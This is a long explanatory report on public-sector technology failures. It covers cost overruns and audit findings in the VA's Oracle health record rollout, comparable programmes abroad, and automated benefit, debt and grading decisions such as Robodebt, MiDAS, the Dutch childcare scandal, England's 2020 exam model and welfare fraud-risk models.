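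Opinion outside the department is divided. In *Beyond Go-Live*, the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), a veterans' organisation that had criticised the early deployments, credits VA with listening to concerns and changing its approach. The association representing VA's physicians and dentists wants further deployments to wait for independent patient safety reviews and fixes at existing sites (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said employees at the new sites had told lawmakers that many of the problems from the first six sites remained.

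VA plans 26 more sites in 2027 and aims to finish by November 2031. That leaves about 125 hospitals for the last four years, or roughly 32 a year. The 2026 sites went live at an annual rate of 26, so VA would have to sustain a somewhat faster pace while supporting a growing number of hospitals already using the system.

### What each cost figure includes

VA and its advisers have published several cost figures since 2018. The figures cover different years, and some leave out the cost of running the system after installation, called "sustainment" in budget documents.

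| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10bn | Ceiling on the ten-year Cerner contract |
| 2019 | $16.1bn | The contract, plus $6.1bn for technology infrastructure and programme management |
| 2022 | $49.8bn | $32.7bn for 13 years of implementation and $17.1bn for 15 years of sustainment |
| September 2025 | $37.2bn | Rollout through 2031 |
| August 2026 | $27bn | New ceiling on the Oracle contract |
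| September 2026 | About $48bn | About $37bn for the rollout and $11bn for sustainment |
| November 2026 | $56.5bn | VA's latest estimate, which auditors have been unable to verify |

MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question VA’s EHRM Program Cost Estimate as April Restart Nears* describes what the 2019 and 2022 estimates cover. VA commissioned the 2022 estimate from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research body that advises the US government. It is the only independent estimate in the table. It predates the reset, so it does not include the cost of the pause.

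The $37.2 billion covers only the rollout, so it should be compared with the $32.7 billion for implementation, an increase of 14%. In late 2025 lawmakers discussed the $37.2 billion as a life cycle cost, which made the programme look a quarter cheaper than in 2022. The $48 billion total looks close to the independent estimate, but the running costs in the two may cover different periods. At the institute's estimated $1.14 billion a year for sustainment, VA's $11 billion would last less than ten years, not fifteen.

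The 2019 estimate is the earliest baseline for the whole programme. The $37.2 billion rollout figure is 2.3 times that estimate, and the $56.5 billion figure is 3.5 times it, though it may cover more years of operation. If the final cost matches either figure, the programme will be among the roughly one in ten IT projects that cost more than double their estimates.

Harris reports that VA had legally committed $13.84 billion by March 2025, or 86% of the 2019 estimate, when six of about 170 hospitals were live. The Oracle contract made up only $5.85 billion, or 42% of the total. VA's hospital administration accounted for $2.85 billion, which is not an item in the published breakdown of the 2019 estimate. In the nine months to March 2025, the department committed about $1.1 billion, although no new hospital went live. VistA has to keep running at every hospital that has not switched, so delays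 also add to the cost of the old system.

### Why the contract ceiling rose

In August 2026 VA raised the ceiling on the Oracle contract, the most the government may spend under it, from $10 billion to $27 billion. VA has not yet spent the extra $17 billion. VA and Oracle negotiate each piece of work separately, on a time-and-materials basis. The contract covers software licences, hosting, training, testing, data migration and support for hospitals as they switch.

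Officials have given different accounts of why the ceiling had to rise. *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) quotes contracting documents that cite "unanticipated complexities" and extensive customisation for individual sites, and state that VA reached the ceiling sooner than planned. Lawrence, the deputy secretary, told the House committee that VA had "hit the ceiling as planned", but he had not taken part in the negotiations and could not say what had driven the increase.

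In 2022 Mike Sicilia, now one of Oracle's two chief executives, told senators that the company would absorb any costs above $10 billion that arose from "performance or workflow" problems. *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Sicilia defended the new ceiling by pointing to the programme's wider scope. The two positions are compatible because the promise never covered new work, but who pays now depends on how each task is classified. For example, Oracle should bear the cost of correcting a confusing ordering screen if VA treats the correction as a workflow fault, but taxpayers will pay if VA treats it as a new requirement.

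Congress and VA also disagree about what the department disclosed. A VA spokesman said the department had told members in September 2025 about the $37.2 billion. *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the committee's Democratic staff, who said they had not considered the figure reliable because VA "never showed their math". The spokesperson added that VA had not said Oracle would receive nearly $27 billion of it. According to the contracting documents, the ceiling covers sustaining the system as well as deploying it, so some of Oracle's share may belong to the separate $11 billion.

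### The audit recommendations

GAO made 18 recommendations to VA about the programme between June 2020 and March 2025. In February 2025 VA had fully implemented one of the 15 made by then. By August 2026 it had implemented four of the 18. The other 14 were still open, four of them partly implemented, and they included all 12 that GAO had classed as priorities. In its November testimony, GAO put the number not fully implemented at 11.

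This count gives equal weight to unequal recommendations. One of the four completed recommendations was to set a baseline and target for each of VA's nine performance measures, which VA did within six months. Those still open in August included the independent operational assessment, measures for the quality of data moved from VistA, and an updated independent estimate of whole-life cost. VA agreed with nearly all of GAO's recommendations, so most remained open because VA had not finished the work or could not prove that it had.

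The cost estimate has been the hardest to obtain. Washington Technology's *VA needs updated cost estimate and rollout schedule for EHR, watchdog says* (2025) reports that VA accepted the recommendation only "in principle". The department planned to estimate costs up to May 2028, when the contract would end, although it acknowledged that many hospitals would not have the system by then. That estimate would have left out most of the remaining rollout.

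Congress then withheld 30% of the programme's $3.4 billion for fiscal year 2026 until July, pending an updated cost estimate and a site-by-site schedule. VA began the Michigan deployments before July, and in September Harris testified that GAO still had no cost estimate from the department. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* that in November auditors were still waiting for the records behind the $56.5 billion. GAO also found that the programme still lacked a complete master schedule, which would list all the required work and show how a delay to one task affects the others.

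### Why the military finished first

The military began using Millennium in 2017 at four facilities in Washington State and completed its last deployment in March 2024. Its rollout took about seven years, and VA now expects its own to take eleven.

Health Data Management's *VA to spend $10B on Cerner EHR to replace legacy system* reported that VA's health system was about three times the size of the military's, with 2.5 times as many facilities and 3.7 times as many interfaces (connections for exchanging data with other software). VA's original price looks low by comparison. The military awarded its contract in 2015 for $4.3 billion. Three times that is $12.9 billion, which is more than VA's first ceiling of $10 billion. This is a rough check because the two contracts did not cover identical work, but VA could have made it before signing.

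The military also responded differently to early trouble. In 2018 the Pentagon's independent testing office examined the first sites and judged the system neither operationally effective nor suitable. The military did not begin its next group of sites until September 2019. VA also paused after Spokane, but further serious problems emerged at its next four hospitals, and it had no equivalent outside assessment before it decided to continue.

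VA's 130 versions of VistA probably made its job harder as well, because staff at each hospital were used to a slightly different system. With only two programmes, which differ in size, independent testing and the software they replaced, we cannot tell how much each factor contributed to the gap. The military's completion date shows only that every site has the software, not whether its clinicians are satisfied with it.

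### Three days in Västra Götaland

Västra Götaland, the Swedish region around Gothenburg, runs its own hospitals and chose Millennium to replace its older record systems. The first staff began using it on 12 November 2024. Three days later the region halted it because of the risk to patients, and staff returned to their previous systems. The region later reviewed what had gone wrong. Skåne, in southern Sweden, had bought the same product but had not yet started using it.

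VA halted its rollout two and a half years after the first launch, and the hospitals that were already live kept using the software throughout the reset. Västra Götaland, by contrast, stopped using its system. Returning to the old systems is simplest in the first few days, when few patients have records only in the new one. After some months, a hospital has to move all the new data back to the old systems, which carries its own safety risks. A region that wants to be able to stop quickly therefore needs to keep its old systems ready during the launch and decide beforehand who can order the return.

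The halt probably protected patients, but a three-day trial gives little evidence of how the product would have performed with more time to fix its problems. The rollout failed at its first site after years of preparation, so the region learned about the most serious problems only after paying for most of the pre-launch work.

### England's National Programme for IT

The British government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 to give the health service in England shared digital systems. Its main goal was an electronic care record for every patient by 2010. Officials divided England into regions and signed large contracts with a few suppliers to install record systems in each. In 2006 the National Audit Office put the programme's total cost at £12.4 billion.

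The programme gave the health service a national broadband network and replaced X-ray film with digital images, but the detailed care records for hospitals fared much worse. Two main suppliers, Accenture and Fujitsu, left before finishing their regions. In May 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care record systems had not been value for money, and it had no confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be better spent. In September 2011 ministers announced that they would dismantle the programme and let local organisations choose their own systems. Some of the contracts continued for years afterwards.

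In 2013 the National Audit Office reviewed the programme's final accounts of costs and benefits. The Department of Health expected the programme to cost £9.8 billion, excluding the outcome of a legal dispute with Fujitsu, and to produce benefits worth £10.7 billion. By March 2012 the Department had spent £7.3 billion, but the programme had produced only £3.7 billion of benefits, and the rest were forecast. The expected cost was lower than the 2006 estimate partly because hospitals never received many of the planned systems.

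### Planned and actual results

In the table, "planned" means the earliest whole-programme figure or date available, or the contract value where there is none.

| Programme | Planned cost | Actual or latest cost | Planned dates | Actual dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA, first three attempts | Not given | $1.1bn over the last six years | Not given | 2001 to 2017 | Abandoned |
| VA, fourth attempt | $16.1bn (2019) | $13.84bn committed by March 2025; latest estimate $56.5bn | About ten years from 2018 | First site October 2020; completion now due November 2031 | 19 of about 170 centres live |
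| US military | $4.3bn (contract only) | Not given | Not given | 2017 to March 2024 | Installed at all planned sites |
| Västra Götaland | Not given | Not given | Launch on 12 November 2024, then wider use | Halted 15 November 2024 | Staff returned to the old systems |
| England's National Programme for IT | £12.4bn (2006) | £9.8bn (2013 forecast) | Care record for every patient by 2010 | Dismantled from September 2011 | Network and digital imaging delivered; care records largely not |

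## How did automated decisions on benefits, debts and grades go wrong?

In the four cases here, most of the harm came from rules that officials had chosen, such as treating an unanswered letter as proof of a debt. Bugs played a small part. The software's output was the official decision or came close to it, and people received it as a debt, a fraud finding, a demand for repayment or an exam grade. England dropped its rule after four days, while Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands kept theirs for years.

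### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a debt recovery scheme popularly known as "Robodebt". It compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income that employers had reported to the tax office. The department had done this for years, but staff had picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details before claiming money back. Under the new scheme, the department could raise a debt from the tax figures alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, examined how this happened.

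Social security law ties benefit to a person's actual income in each fortnight, but employers reported one total for a period that could be as long as the whole financial year. To compare these totals with the fortnightly records, the software divided each one evenly across the fortnights it covered, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then is out of work and on benefit for the other 13, declaring everything correctly. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the worker earned nothing. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 per fortnight on benefit, or A$5,525 in total, although the worker owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand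 to about A$6,078.

Averaging causes no error for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. With these figures, the error is close to its largest for someone who works about half the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed to the error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

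Staff had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that the earnings had been regular. Now it applied automatically if the person did not reply or could not explain the difference. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how hard averaging was to avoid. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some recipients confirmed the annual total because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the department would then average it.

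### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Before the scheme began, DHS had evidence that averaging rarely produced the right amount. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the inquiry's report. The figure does not give the size or direction of the differences, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing.

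Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned in the same year that averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that ministers considered in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and stated that the way the department assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change.

In a pilot with 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60% did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but it never got past the draft stage. The department used averaging when people did not respond, so it could have predicted from the pilot that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online phase.

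The online system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing these bugs would not have solved the main problem, because averaging produced false debts even when the software worked correctly.

In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial release with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. By December there were many reports of wrong debts in the press and on social media, and some people had first heard of their debts from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister that month and explained the effects of averaging. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017,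 but the government continued averaging for almost three more years.

DHS defended the scheme with the misleading statistic that about 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics read this as a 20% error rate, but the true rate was probably much higher because the 80% included letters that produced false debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available. Social Services officials had at first withheld their 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then dismissed it with a false account of how the scheme had changed. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and DHS corrected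 the individual cases it lost while continuing to average everyone else's income. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had the opinion finalised.

Two recipients sued in the Federal Court in 2019, forcing the government to address whether the debts were lawful. DHS recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt to nil in the hope of avoiding a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. Deanna Amato's case ended in November 2019 with a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from the tax data alone, and the scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

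### What Robodebt cost

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave higher totals, A$1.76 billion and 526,000 people, in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* (Shorten, 2023). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the debts that others had not yet paid.

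The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. It was confident that there had been other such deaths, but Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, could not say how many.

The scheme also lost money. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion between 2014-15 and 2021-22 but achieved an estimated A$406 million, about 8.5%. Implementing the scheme, running it and winding it back cost A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million. One reason for the shortfall was an assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches must contain hundreds of thousands of debts, but staff had probably already recovered most of the money from the files they checked each year.

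Those figures stop in 2022, and the government has since agreed to pay more. A first class action, settled in 2020 on the day set for trial, paid about A$112 million. After lawyers for the group appealed against that settlement, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) announced a second one worth A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The second settlement and the net loss together cost the public roughly A$1.1 billion. People who asked for an individual assessment can expect payments to begin in mid-2028, twelve years after the first automated letters.

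Information Age reports a larger total from the class action lawyers, who say more than A$2.4 billion was "won or refunded". That sum appears to include cancelled debts that people had never paid, so it measures what the group gained rather than what the government spent.

### The findings about officials

The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The chapter is now public and the investigations it recommended are complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. In the *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally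 misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither case went to prosecutors, because key admissions to investigators cannot be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

The other four, including Scott Morrison, did not engage in corrupt conduct. Morrison had approved the idea as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption body blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice. The royal commission had been harsher in 2023, finding that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry about the law. The two findings are compatible because a minister can neglect a duty without being corrupt.

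### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, automatically determined whether they had committed fraud, and then collected money from them by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that MiDAS cost $52 million.

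MiDAS used logic trees, in which each answer to a fixed question leads to another question or to a result. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Not returning it, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, led to a fraud finding, according to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Fraud involves intent to deceive, and an unreturned form is weak evidence of that because the claimant may have moved or stopped checking an online account after finding work.

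Staff handled some of the cases, but they had to follow the same rules as the software and so could not catch the rules' mistakes. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the agency applied the same logic trees whether or not the process was fully automatic, and that these required a fraud finding whenever a claimant did not reply. The court also found that the claimants had shown enough evidence of inadequate notice to bring their case.

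Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong. That is a precision of 7%, compared with 25% for the invented benefit test described earlier. The error rate may differ among the cases the state did not review. If it were the same, there would be about 50,000 wrong findings in total. The agency says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, which can be consistent with that total because one person could have several cases.

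Claimants appealed the findings, and in 2015 they sued the agency in federal court. That August the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings and gave the decisions to trained staff, who contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Some of that growth may have come from correct findings, but the state had returned only $5.4 million to wrongly accused people by the end of 2016.

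Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings ended. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that it covered only people who had been forced to pay, or had lost a tax refund, without a chance to give their side. *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' law firm Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, says that more than 3,000 people can share the money. That is less than $6,700 each before legal fees, and most of the 40,000 will receive nothing from it. The agency also awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports, one and a half times the cost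 of the original system. Only part of that is a repair cost, since any system of that age would eventually need replacing.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost. The Tax Administration pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the exact amount later. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they were entitled to keep, and some had to repay their entire benefit for several years. A risk model and a harsh reading of the law caused different parts of the damage, though accounts of the scandal often blame the algorithm.

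From 2013 the Tax Administration used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model took account of whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff had to look for a fault without being told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that the Tax Administration's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million the following year.

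The size of the debt depended on how the law was interpreted. Until October 2019 the Tax Administration reclaimed the whole benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading. For example, suppose a parent's childcare cost €15,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €12,000, and the parent could prove paying only €2,700 of the remaining €3,000. A proportionate rule would recover a few hundred euros, but under the all-or-nothing rule the parent had to repay €12,000. Low-income families received the largest benefits, so they also faced the largest debts.

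The way officials collected the debts made the harm worse. They labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, and the label barred those parents from an affordable repayment plan. The Tax Administration could also deduct the debt from a family's other benefits. Parents lost savings, jobs and homes as a result.

A neutral model would therefore have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent with one missing receipt would still have lost a year's benefit. If recovery had been proportionate, the debts would have been much smaller, though a biased model would still have been discriminatory. Fraud teams also reached some victims without the model, by investigating whole childcare agencies and stopping payments to all the parents who used them, as they did in 2014 with about 300 families. The number of victims the model picked out is uncertain,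 but whatever it was, the law and the recovery practice account for most of the financial damage.

A lawyer for some of those families, two members of parliament, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL gradually exposed the scandal. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 2014 group in August 2017, and the Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law in 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law and also blamed parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

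In March 2020 ministers set aside about €500 million for compensation. By 2025 official estimates of the total cost had passed €10 billion. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had accepted roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each was due at least €30,000, which comes to about €1.2 billion in total. The rest covers larger individual losses, private debts, support for children and former partners, and the staff who assess the claims.

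### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to submit the grade that each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. The teachers' grades would have given an A or A\* to about 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, compared with about 25% in 2019. To keep results close to those of earlier years, Ofqual replaced most of the teachers' grades with grades from a statistical model.

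For each subject in each school, the model estimated what share of students should receive each grade:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

*C* is the share of the school's students who achieved that grade in recent years. *q* is the share that national data would predict for this year's students, given their earlier exam results, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's previous students. The difference between *q* and *p* adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. *r* is the share of students whose earlier results were available, so the adjustment shrinks where data are missing.

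Suppose 10% of a school's past history students received an A. Prior results predict 14% for this year's group and 12% for the past students, and no data are missing. The model gives 10 + (14 − 12) = 12%, or three As in a class of 25. These go to the three students their teachers ranked highest, and the fourth does not get an A, however good that student's work was.

A student's own performance therefore affected the grade mainly through the ranking. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned an A\* was unlikely to get one, while the lowest-ranked student could fail because someone in an earlier year had failed. The method needed a reasonable number of students, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for classes of five or fewer and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones. Private schools teach more small classes, so they benefited more from teachers' generous grading.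 Their share of A and A\* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with about 2 points at state comprehensives.

When students received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of entries, some 280,000, had a grade below the one their teachers had submitted. Teachers' grades were too high on average, and nobody can know what students would have scored in exams that never took place, so the 39% is not an error rate, though it is often quoted as one. Ofqual's test of the model on 2019 students is a better guide to its accuracy. The model reproduced the exact grade for roughly six entries in ten, with wide variation between subjects. The test favoured the model, because Ofqual ranked the 2019 students by their real exam marks, while in 2020 it had only teachers' judgments.

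Scotland had abandoned a similar model two days before England's results came out. In England, ministers offered appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher. GCSE results, for 16-year-olds, came out three days later on the same basis. Universities had to find room for students who now met the conditions of their offers, and the government lifted its cap on student numbers. The grades were far more generous than in previous years, which made them harder for universities and employers to compare.

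### Why one system lasted days and the others years

England's grading model may have been no less accurate than the others, but the students it harmed could see the problem at once. Hundreds of thousands of students received results on the same morning, and many could compare them with what their teachers had expected. University places depended on the grades, so the matter was urgent for families in every constituency. Schools had already submitted their own grades, and ministers could switch to those without recalculating anything or giving up revenue.

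People in the other cases received letters one at a time, over months or years. Many assumed they had made a mistake, or could not find the old payslips and receipts that would have cleared them. Australian debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. Being accused of dishonesty also made it harder for claimants to speak up and easier for ministers to dismiss their complaints. The governments also expected to gain from the errors, since Australia had already counted the savings in its budget and Michigan was collecting penalties.

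The same difference appears in the time between the first public alarm and the decision to stop, which was about 35 months for Robodebt (from December 2016) and about 26 months in the Netherlands (from the Ombudsman's report). Large-scale data matching has continued since, and in 2025 Britain stopped some families' child benefit because of incomplete travel records.

The cost of redress is a poor measure of harm. Michigan's settlement equals about $500 for each person wrongly accused, while the Dutch programme will cost about €250,000 for each accepted parent. Dutch families did suffer very large losses, but the gap is also wide because the Dutch government chose to compensate broadly and Michigan's settlement excluded most of those accused.

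| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Exam grades, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Annual income spread evenly over fortnights | Unanswered questionnaire treated as fraud | Biased selection, then repayment of the full benefit for small faults | Grades tied to a school's past results |
| Running time | July 2015 to November 2019 | Late 2013 to August 2015 | Risk model from 2013; all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 | 13 to 17 August 2020 |
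| Number affected | 433,000 to 526,000 people | About 40,000 people wrongly accused | Roughly 40,000 parents accepted as victims by 2025 | About 280,000 A-level entries lowered |
| Error rate | Over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones (2014 analysis) | 93% of reviewed findings wrong | Not known | True rate unknowable; about 40% in a test on 2019 data |
| How it came to light | Press reports and welfare groups, then court cases | Appeals and lawsuits, then a state review | Lawyer, Ombudsman, members of parliament and journalists | Students, on results day |
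| Expected savings | A$4.77bn; A$406m achieved | Not given | Not given | None; it replaced cancelled exams |
| Repair cost | A$746m refunded; about A$660m in two settlements, including costs | $5.4m repaid by 2016; $20m settlement; $78m replacement system | More than €10bn (estimate) | Not given |

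## Do systems that only advise officials do less harm?

Advisory systems probably take money from fewer people by mistake, because an official can stop a bad case before payments end. But the official sees a case only after the software has picked it, so this review cannot spare anyone the investigation. The number of wrong outcomes it prevents depends on whether officials can recognise a wrongly flagged case, and the evidence on that is mixed.

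### What a final decision can prevent

In the hypothetical benefit test described earlier, officers would have to review all 49,000 eligible claimants whom the test wrongly flagged. If they upheld 5% of those flags, 2,450 eligible people would lose their benefits. Better reviewers can reduce those losses, but the agency can reduce the number of eligible people under review only by flagging fewer people or using a more precise tool.

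An investigation can mean a day's delay, months of requests for documents, or a stranger interviewing someone's children. The person being investigated can also lose money if the agency suspends payments while it checks.

### Welfare scores in Rotterdam and Sweden

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The model scored each person using 315 pieces of information. Reporters from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and tested how personal characteristics affected the scores. They reported in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch tended to raise a person's score.

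Investigators still decided each case, but they could demand bank statements or visit a home first. The model's inputs also depended partly on human judgment, since some came from caseworkers' notes. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism were treated the same. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after the city's audit office had warned of biased results. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for the same purpose.

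The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to select which claims to investigate for a benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2017 it investigated about 5,000 claimants picked by the model and about 1,000 picked at random. The random group included people the model would have ignored, so outsiders can estimate both how often it flagged people wrongly and how often it missed people it should have flagged. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed those records in 2024 and found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others.

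Sweden's social insurance inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. According to Amnesty International, investigators in the highest-risk cases could search a claimant's social media accounts, obtain records from schools and banks, and question neighbours. An innocent parent might therefore keep the benefit but still have their neighbours questioned. The agency withdrew the model in 2025, while Sweden's data protection authority was examining it.

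### Britain's model for advance payments

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an unusually detailed analysis of one of its models. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. A member of staff then approves or refuses each flagged request.

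The review has sensible protections against over-reliance on the model. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), explains that staff see no risk rating and do not know that the model sent them the case. They also receive a random selection of requests the model rated low-risk, so they can infer little from a referral alone. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day.

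The assessment uses requests from April 2024 to March 2025 to compare how often the model referred each group's requests and how often staff then refused the referred ones. A ratio of 1 means the same rate as the comparison group. The last column is the product of the first two, the relative chance that a request was both referred and refused.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Refusal ratio among referrals | Referred and refused |
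|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's referrals. Many of the extra checks on older people therefore fell on genuine claimants. The model referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, though the over-65s made up only 0.1% of the data.

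The nationality result is harder to judge. Staff refused about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals, so by that standard the model was equally accurate for both. But it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, which made their requests at least 2.27 times as likely to be checked and then approved. Equal accuracy by that standard doesn't make genuine claimants in each group equally likely to be checked. DWP assured the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). If so, other information in the requests presumably produces the gap.

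DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, and said it would retrain the model. It could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few referred claimants had answered its equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that also found disparities linked to disability. In the 2024-25 figures, the model was much less likely to refer people who reported an illness than others, but DWP warns that a reported illness is not a reliable stand-in for disability.

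DWP counts a referral as correct when staff refuse payment, so a reviewer's wrong refusal counts as a success for the model. DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, its refusal rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, and the ratio could not exceed two. DWP must therefore have sampled the same fraction of each group or weighted the results.

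DWP does not publish the model's precision. At the top of its range, fraud and error account for £60 million of £0.8 billion in advances, or 7.5%. If staff refused the same share of requests in the random sample, the model's precision would be about 22%, meaning staff approved more than three flagged requests for every one they refused. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of money as a share of requests.

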